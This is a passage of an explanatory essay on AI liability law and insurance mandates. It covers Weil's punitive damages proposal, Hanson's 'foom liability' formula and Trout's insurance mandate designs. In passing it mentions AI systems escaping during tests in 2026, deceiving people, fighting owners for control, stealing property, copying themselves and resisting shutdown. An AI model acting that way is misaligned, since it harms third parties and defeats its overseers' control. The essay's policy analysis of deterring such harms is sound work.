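Weil replies that juries already put numbers on things that are hard to measure, such as pain and suffering. He says they can be imprecise as long as they aren't systematically biased, because a developer responds to the average award it expects. That works only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Otherwise, the more juries disagree, the less it expects to pay. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and half of all juries award $20 billion while the other half award nothing. The average award is correct, but a developer with $10 billion would pay only about $5 billion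 on average.

Trout calls punitive damages a noisy signal for this reason, and suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. In the example, a $200 million precaution saved the developer $500 million. Spending $100 million on lawyers would save the developer just as much if it halved the chance of losing in court. Trout proposes that the state instead charge developers a fee before training.

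The jury's role also brings back the problem that insurance was supposed to avoid, because a public body would again have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator deciding whether to require a costly safeguard has to make the estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from the way the system failed. He adds that the regulator must also know which safeguards work.

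This is a good answer to people who favour detailed safety rules. It is less persuasive as a defence of a market in risk, because jurors lose nothing if their estimate is wrong. An insurer covering these awards would have money at stake, but it would be predicting juries' estimates of the danger, so its premium would track the danger only as well as those estimates did.

### Obstacles in US law

US courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which Weil explains is a step beyond negligence. The company in his clinical trial example could owe compensation under strict liability but would probably owe no punitive damages.

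State courts could drop this requirement, but Weil doesn't expect them to. He points out that they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's version either, even though both are far more prestigious than he is. Legislatures could drop it too, but when they change injury law, they almost always do it to limit liability. Weil hopes for a moment when politicians are considering a ban on large models, and making developers pay for their risks looks moderate by comparison.

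The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that, in practice, few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the main example, punitive damages of nine times the compensation would come to $900 million. The developer would expect to pay $90 million, or 9% of the expected uninsurable harm. In Weil's clinical trial, the $2 billion punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and a limit of nine times would cut it to $90 million.

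The Court also said there are no rigid benchmarks, and it has allowed much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions of dollars. Courts can therefore consider potential harm when they assess punitive damages.

But only potential harm to the plaintiff counts (JD Supra). In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a case about a smoker's death, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit (Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Extent to Which State Court Juries May Consider* (2007)).

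Nearly all the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff. Even if the catastrophe in the example were certain to kill the plaintiff, a 0.01% chance of losing a life valued at $10 million would account for only $1,000 of the $1 billion. The rest is potential harm to people outside the case.

According to Troutman's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Punitive Damages Decision*, juries may treat a risk to others as a sign of how badly the defendant behaved, but may not punish the defendant directly for harming them. A law journal comment, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*, calls this distinction confusing and arguably contradictory. It would not let a jury set punitive damages by multiplying a probability by $10 trillion.

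Trout also objects that the proposal is unprecedented and may violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil thinks a statute would help, because it would warn developers in advance what they might owe. That would address the complaint that the penalty came as a surprise, but not obviously the objection to punishing a defendant for harm to people who aren't part of the lawsuit. A fine collected by the state might avoid that objection, since the state can act for everyone who was at risk, but the payment would no longer be damages awarded to a plaintiff.

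Wrongful death law creates another difficulty. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they have lost, but nobody can recover the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil notes that damages for quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would be left. He doesn't think a court that accepted the rest of his argument would apply the rule so literally, but he wants legislatures to change it.

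### Who receives the money

In the clinical trial, each participant would receive 200 times what the injury cost. Payments that large could give people a reason to expose themselves to a minor injury from an AI system, or to invent one. Weil has proposed sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. In the wider debate about such arrangements, *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021) discusses funds that courts, legislatures or settling parties can create for the public's benefit.

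A fund could make it cheaper for the developer to settle. If 90% of the punitive damages went to the fund, each participant who won at trial would receive $2.1 million. The developer could offer each of the 100 participants slightly more than that and pay about $210 million in total instead of $2.01 billion. To prevent this, the law would have to give the fund a share of settlements or a right to object to them.

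### Whether insurers may pay

Even if courts awarded these damages, insurance premiums might not reflect them. Some states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, on the grounds that a wrongdoer who can pass on a punishment hasn't been punished. These include California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and New York. Delaware allows insurance for punitive damages. Florida forbids it for a company's own misconduct but allows it when the company is liable only because of what an employee did. Some companies get around the bans by buying cover in Bermuda.

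The table applies this difference to the main example. It assumes that premiums equal expected claims, that the developer always insures the $100 million of compensation, and that where the law allows cover for punitive damages, it also requires enough cover to pay the whole award.

| Developer's assets | Insurers may cover punitive damages | Premium | Expected payment from its own assets |
|---|---|---|---|
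| $50 billion | No | $10 million | $1 billion |
| $50 billion | Yes | $1.01 billion | – |
| $2 billion | No | $10 million | $200 million |
| $2 billion | Yes | $1.01 billion | – |

The richer developer has the same total at stake with or without a ban. A ban might even make it more careful, because an insurer that couldn't observe the developer's precautions would charge the same premium regardless of them. For the start-up, a ban removes about four fifths of the charge. If it had to insure the full award, the annual premium would be more than half its assets, so it would probably not deploy the system.

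Filan raised the problem of developers who don't take catastrophic risk seriously, and Weil replied that compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. In California, that answer would fail for the risks Weil's punitive damages are meant to cover, because an insurer that is forbidden to pay punitive damages has no reason to assess how likely a catastrophe is.

A statute could remove the legal obstacle by allowing insurers to cover these punitive awards. The usual reason for banning such cover would also be weaker, since developers would owe the money without having acted maliciously. But cover would still be scarce. If a developer could buy only $2 billion of insurance, a 10% chance of a $10 billion award would add less than $200 million to its premium, and it would have to pay more than $8 billion itself if it lost.

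### Hanson's foom liability

In *Foom Liability* (2023), Robin Hanson proposed charging developers for near misses. He reasoned that an AI system could rapidly improve itself and kill everyone only if many things went wrong at once, so there should be many more cases in which only some of them go wrong, such as when a system tries to hide its plans and fails. If developers had to pay more the closer they came to disaster, they would also work to avoid the disaster itself.

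His formula for the total damages is *D = (M + H) × F^N*. *H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. *N* here is a count of how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
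- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 3. A developer whose system does $100 million of harm would owe $110 million if the system meets none of the conditions, about $8.9 billion if it meets four and about $80 billion if it meets six. If the system meets four conditions but does no harm, the developer would still owe $810 million. Hanson's version could therefore impose large damages for an escape like those of 2026, if the law let someone sue without having suffered a loss.

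Hanson's formula doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Weil says Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but doubts the formula would do so. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would have to decide whether a system was "sort of" improving itself. With *F* at 3, each such decision changes the damages by a factor of three.

Weil also considers it arbitrary to give every condition the same weight. An AI stealing a password would count as much as an AI fighting its owner for control, although the second seems a much stronger sign of danger. A developer that halved the chance of catastrophe would pay no less unless doing so also changed the harm or one of the eight answers. Weil would still welcome a formula with inputs that juries could estimate easily, and thinks a legislature could write one into law if it was good enough. His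 own formula is designed to calculate the right quantity, but he admits that some of its inputs are very hard to estimate.

Hanson presented his idea as a compromise between people who disagree about the danger. If near misses never happen, developers pay little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to argue that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, said the idea could help if governments enforced it worldwide. Peter McCluskey wrote in a forum reply, also called *Foom Liability*, that he first saw it as almost a total ban on advanced AI but came to see it as a modest improvement on a ban or a pause.

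### Weil's later work

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that injury law should mostly fill gaps until proper AI regulation is in place, partly because injury law can't deal adequately with very large harms. They also worried that courts would adapt too slowly. Weil agreed that existing law falls short on large harms, but replied that punitive damages could fix this and that a legislature could set the rules before the first case.

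Weil and colleagues later recommended expanding punitive damages for uninsurable risks in their report on AI insurance. Weil presented the proposal again in a February 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, alongside strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's capabilities.

A month earlier, Weil and Daniel Reti had proposed catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers. They expect the bonds' safety-linked coupon to make extinction less likely as well, and no jury would have to put a value on extinction. But a coupon of $10 million a year would be only 1% of the $1 billion of expected harm in the example.

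## What a mandate would have to require

A law can force developers to buy insurance without making anyone safer. If the insurer never inspects anything and charges the same premium however the developer behaves, the law only changes who pays after an accident. That helps victims when the developer couldn't have paid them itself, but it also gives developers less reason to be careful if they could have covered the damages on their own.

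Trout therefore argues that a mandate reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to make developers more careful outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. Developers are less careful when they are insured, especially if the policy's limit is high, but the insurer counteracts this through inspections, discounts, policy conditions and safety research.

Suppose society would be best off if a developer spent $1 billion a year on preventing catastrophes, but competition leads it to spend only $400 million. Being insured then leads it to cut this to $300 million. If the insurer's efforts raise spending by $250 million, the developer spends $550 million and the mandate has worked. If they raise it by only $50 million, the mandate has done harm, because the developer spends $350 million instead of the original $400 million.

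Another developer would spend $950 million without insurance. Insurance reduces this to $850 million, and even an ideal insurer could raise it only to $1 billion, $50 million more than the developer would spend uninsured. Mandatory insurance can therefore help most where incentives are already poor.

Trout expects little benefit from requiring insurance against ordinary product failures. A chatbot that makes up refund policies annoys the companies that pay for it, so its developer already has a commercial reason to fix it. Insurers are also starting to sell cover for such mistakes without a mandate. He sees much more potential in requiring cover for catastrophes that mostly hurt people other than the developer's customers.

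### Why developers may take too little care

Companies competing for market share benefit from releasing models quickly, and few customers will pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to cause a rare disaster. As evidence that companies neglect safety, Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should get more priority. The survey is a few years old, and what researchers want may differ from what would be efficient.

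A start-up that will run out of money if it falls behind has little reason to worry about a disaster with a 1% yearly chance, because it could go bankrupt either way. An insurer gains nothing when a customer releases a model a month early, so it has less reason to accept the risk. If one insurer covered every developer, it could also impose the same delay on all of them, so none would fall behind the others.

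Safety research is underfunded partly because rivals can copy it. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 billion loss, and a research programme costing $30 million a year would halve that chance for all of them. Each developer would save $10 million a year in expected losses, so none would pay for the programme alone. A single insurer covering all five would save $50 million a year in expected claims, so it would pay. Five competing insurers with one developer each would have the same problem as the developers.

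A mandate also prevents developers from cancelling their policies once the research has made their AI safer. Without one, an insurer that greatly reduced the danger might lose its customers.

Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing details about both companies emerged. They settled abruptly, under pressure from other nuclear companies that feared more bad publicity. Trout expects an AI disaster to hurt careful developers along with the one that caused it, so each has too little reason to protect the industry's reputation. An ordinary insurer wouldn't fully correct this, because it pays claims but doesn't cover lost public trust. A mutual might, because the developers who own it would suffer that loss.

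Even well-meaning developers can misjudge safety, and the danger grows with the number of developers. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Trout also thinks that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. A developer that puts its annual chance of causing a $2 billion loss at 0.1%, when the true chance is 1%, will treat an expected cost of $20 million a year as $2 million. A premium based on the insurer's estimate would correct this. The developer might still think the premium far too high, but it could save money by taking the precautions the insurer rewarded.

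The history of nuclear power complicates this theory. Three Mile Island's owner already had compulsory liability insurance at the time of the accident, and the industry set up its own inspection body and mutual insurer only afterwards. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside investors. It could equally mean that an industry changes its habits only after a disaster, whoever insures it.

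### Two designs

Trout compares a mandate that he expects to achieve very little with one that he thinks could work.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including many small accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
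| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms |
| Captives | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | For example, an A from the rating agency AM Best |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers under the broad mandate, do a little research and then wait for claims. They would exclude catastrophes wherever they legally could. If they had to cover catastrophes, these would be one item in a policy that mostly covered smaller accidents, and a busy underwriter might have little time to assess them.

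Trout may underrate the broad mandate. The judgment-proof problem is worst for small companies, and a narrow mandate would do nothing about them. For example, a company with $2 million in assets could have an AI agent capable of doing $20 million of damage to strangers. But a $100 million policy is clearly inadequate for preventing catastrophes.

The narrow mandate would give the insurer enough at stake to justify properly modelling how a catastrophe could happen. Trout would also require insurers to search for dangers nobody has thought of, as the US terrorism insurance programme does by imagining attacks. He doubts the market would offer $2 billion of cover, so governments would have to encourage a mutual or force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

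The minimum rating matters because insurers, like developers, can have too little money to pay a judgment. An insurer that couldn't pay $2 billion after a catastrophe could charge a low premium, which would attract developers looking for the cheapest way to obey the law.

The liability rule also affects how a single insurer would behave. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If the insurer helps one developer invent a better safeguard, its other customers may look careless and lose lawsuits. So Trout thinks such an insurer would make sure every customer met current standards but would have less interest in raising them. Under strict liability this problem largely disappears, because the insurer pays whether or not the developer met the standard.

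Trout's 2024 proposal combined mandatory insurance with strict, capped and exclusive liability. Exclusive means that only the developer would have to pay. The liability would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have" caused them, which includes some near misses. Making only the developer liable saves scarce insurance by avoiding duplicate policies. If victims of one attack could sue the developer, a cloud company and a business customer, all three might buy $2 billion policies against the same risk. But exclusive liability also removes a reason for the customer to use the model carefully, even when the customer is best placed to prevent the harm.

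### Captives and other ways around the rule

Large companies often meet insurance requirements through captives, which are insurers they own. A captive can be cheaper than an outside insurer and faces fewer filing requirements. Some of the biggest technology groups already own one, and Trout expects them to use captives for AI if the law allows it.

But a captive provides no outside judgement, so an executive who thinks a precaution is unnecessary can tell the captive to agree. It also has little reason to protect its credit rating, because it doesn't need to attract other customers. Trout therefore thinks captives would do almost nothing about overconfidence or the race for market share.

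Trout also wants to ban captives to protect smaller developers. If the largest companies insured themselves, outside insurers might have too few customers to enter the market, leaving start-ups unable to buy the insurance the law requires.

A ban on captives alone would be easy to evade. An outside insurer could issue the policy, keep a small fee and pass all the risk back to the developer's captive through reinsurance. Or the policy could have a $1.9 billion deductible, which would leave the developer paying most of a $2 billion loss. Lawmakers would have to limit both, but they shouldn't forbid deductibles altogether, since a developer that pays part of each loss has more reason to prevent it.

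### Cover that rises with capability

Weil would require developers to have insurance before training a model and again before deploying it, and would raise the amount as models gained dangerous capabilities. A law might require $100 million of cover for a model that couldn't help anyone attack a power grid, $2 billion for one that could, and $20 billion for one that could also copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. A fixed minimum would be too high for the first model or too low for the last.

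Requiring cover before training makes sense because a model can do harm before its release, as in the 2026 escapes, which happened during tests. But a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the first requirement would have to rely on a forecast of its capabilities, probably based on computing power. One solution would be to require modest cover at the start, test the model several times during training, and stop the run if the developer couldn't get the extra cover that the results made necessary.

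This kind of requirement could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities. If a positive test result raised the required cover from $2 billion to $20 billion, a developer might prefer not to run the test. Outside testers would therefore have to run the tests, with enough access to stop the developer from hiding what the model could do.

Weil would require no more cover than private capital can provide, so the amount would stop rising at about $20 billion, even if the next model could do a hundred times as much damage. A law that required more cover than anyone could sell would amount to a ban.

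Any rule that forbids training without an insurance policy works partly as a permit system, because the insurer decides who may proceed. The MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would create a licensing agency and require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

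An insurer would probably be more willing than a government agency to approve a model. The insurer earns a premium only if it approves the model, while officials may get more blame for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful model. But an insurer considers only its own losses. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage and another has a 1% chance of doing $200 billion. With a $2 billion policy limit, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year for either, so it would approve both on the same terms, whereas a good licensing agency would treat them very differently.

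If there were only one insurer, a developer it refused couldn't get insurance elsewhere. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford its premium. Trout is less comfortable with insurers stopping AI development, and says that halting it altogether because insurance is unavailable would be a "pyrrhic victory". Their views are compatible if the insurer refuses because it has found a danger, but not if it refuses because it doesn't understand the technology. A mandate would therefore need to let developers appeal refusals, particularly if the insurer was a mutual owned by the applicant's competitors.

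### How large the incentive would be

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Insurers' informal quotes imply a premium of $120 million to $200 million for a $2 billion policy, which would be 0.24% to 0.4% of that revenue.

Halving the risk would earn an even smaller discount, between $10 million and $100 million a year depending on how the insurer set the loading, or about 2 to 18 hours of OpenAI's revenue. The larger sum could pay for a lot of testing and research, but it wouldn't cover a month's delay that cost OpenAI even 3% of that month's revenue.

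A small developer would find the premium much harder to pay. For Mistral, $120 million would have been four times its annualised revenue in mid-2025. Trout suggests that the cover required of a small developer could depend on its level of activity. That would make the mandate affordable, but the required cover should also depend on capability, because a company with few customers can still train a dangerous model.

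A higher limit would increase the pressure on large developers. At the same rates, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year, or 2.4% to 4% of OpenAI's revenue. Nobody knows whether those rates would hold for a policy that large, or whether anyone would sell one.

### Whether conditions would matter more

An insurer's power to refuse cover looks much stronger than its power to change the premium. If a developer couldn't train or release models without a policy, losing the policy would put most of its revenue at risk. It should therefore be willing to meet a condition of cover that costs $500 million a year, even though no plausible discount would persuade it to spend that much.

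But the insurer may not want to insist on the condition. Suppose it halves a 1% annual chance of a claim for the full $2 billion, saving the insurer an expected $10 million a year. If the developer offers an extra $50 million a year in premiums to have the condition dropped, both companies gain, so they will probably agree. If the accident would do $200 billion of damage, the condition would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm a year.

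An insurer that can put a price on waiving a condition of coverage has no reason to be much stricter than its own expected losses justify. Conditions matter more than price mainly when the insurer can't tell how dangerous a waiver would be. It may then refuse coverage at any premium, as cyber insurers do when applicants lack some basic precautions. This could happen quite often with frontier AI because insurers know so little about it, but it may become less common as they learn more and start to sell waivers.

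Lawmakers could prevent such deals by writing conditions into the mandate. For example, they could bar insurers from covering a developer that refused outside inspections or had no tested way to shut down its models. These would be ordinary safety rules that insurers enforce. They may still be an improvement on premiums alone, but the government would have to decide which precautions are essential.

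### Objections to a mandate

Insurers, like developers facing punitive damages, might save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. An insurer pays for safeguards every year but for lawyers only after an accident. If an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a blackout, $50 million of legal work after a blackout costs an average of $1 million a year. Strict liability would give lawyers less to argue about, but they could still dispute whether the model caused the blackout, so lawmakers might also have to require developers to keep detailed logs.

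An insurer with billions of dollars at stake might also lobby to limit liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby against such limits, that courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. This is moderately reassuring, but those reforms affected many industries, while a single insurer of frontier AI would lobby alongside some of the richest companies in the world. These companies already have reasons to oppose liability, so the insurer might not add much to their influence.

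Politicians could use a mandate as an excuse not to regulate. Trout takes this danger seriously but points out that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers, for example, promoted airbags and then lobbied the government to require them. In 2024 he wrote that a mandate was no substitute for regulation. That seems right, because insurers care little about losses above their policy limits.

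Geistfeld's objection that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off applies when developers pass their premiums on to customers. Suppose a customer could insure against certain injuries through a health policy for $25 a year, but the same protection through the developer costs $40 because injured people have to sue and both sides need lawyers. If strict liability prevents only $5 worth of injuries, the customer is $10 worse off.

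This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday product failures, but a much weaker one against a mandate limited to catastrophes. Most victims of a blackout would not be the developer's customers, and many couldn't have bought insurance against it at any price. The mandate would also raise customers' prices very little. If OpenAI raised all its prices by the same percentage to cover a premium of $120 million to $200 million, a $20 monthly subscription would cost 5 to 8 cents more.

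A related objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model does $50 million of harm and $100 million of good, but its developer can charge customers only $30 million. Under strict liability the developer would withdraw the model, and the world would lose a net benefit of $50 million.

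### The law in December 2026

Neither the federal government nor any US state appears to require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models cause. The political debate is still about who should be liable.

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks say existing liability law would work better. But few precedents establish who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable. Insurers would find it hard to price policies while developers' duties are this unclear.

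Several proposals in Congress would make the duties clearer. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That seems to cover an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company. It less clearly covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid, since the model would be doing what its user intended. Hashim and colleagues call the liability clause ambitious, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

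Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties and attorneys general sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A Republican discussion draft from March 2026 would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). A bipartisan group of senators has called for criminal as well as civil liability for misuse of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). None of these accounts mentions compulsory insurance.

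California came close to enacting a law that dealt with liability, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53 doesn't focus on liability for harm and that it caps financial penalties at $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. The reports could still help an insurer. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), Weil and Arnold argued that transparency rules would make both liability and private contracts work better.

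In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic proposed that the state concentrate on companies that had caused catastrophes instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. Courts would consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. This is close to negligence, so an insurer would charge a company less if it had a good plan, and the premium would not reflect the risk of accidents that happened despite the plan. In October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If so, preventing such releases would depend more on the threat of liability.

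State legislators who want strict liability can copy the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It would apply when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. Parent companies that manage a developer's AI work would also count as developers, so a group couldn't avoid liability by moving its lab into a subsidiary with few assets. Developers couldn't use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

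The model bill doesn't require insurance, so a start-up with $2 billion could cause $100 billion of damage and leave 98% of it unpaid. But if a richer company had also contributed to the AI model, the bill would let victims collect the whole amount from that company. Trout's mandate would fit well with such a law, because it would make sure that at least the first $2 billion of the liability the law created could be paid.

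The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation after the recent incidents with AI agents. A separate Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. People can claim for injuries from a defective AI product without proving that its maker was careless, but companies can't use the directive to recover their own losses, so it would not help an electricity company whose grid was attacked.

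In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. The proposal resembled Trout's broad mandate but had far lower limits, and it never became law.
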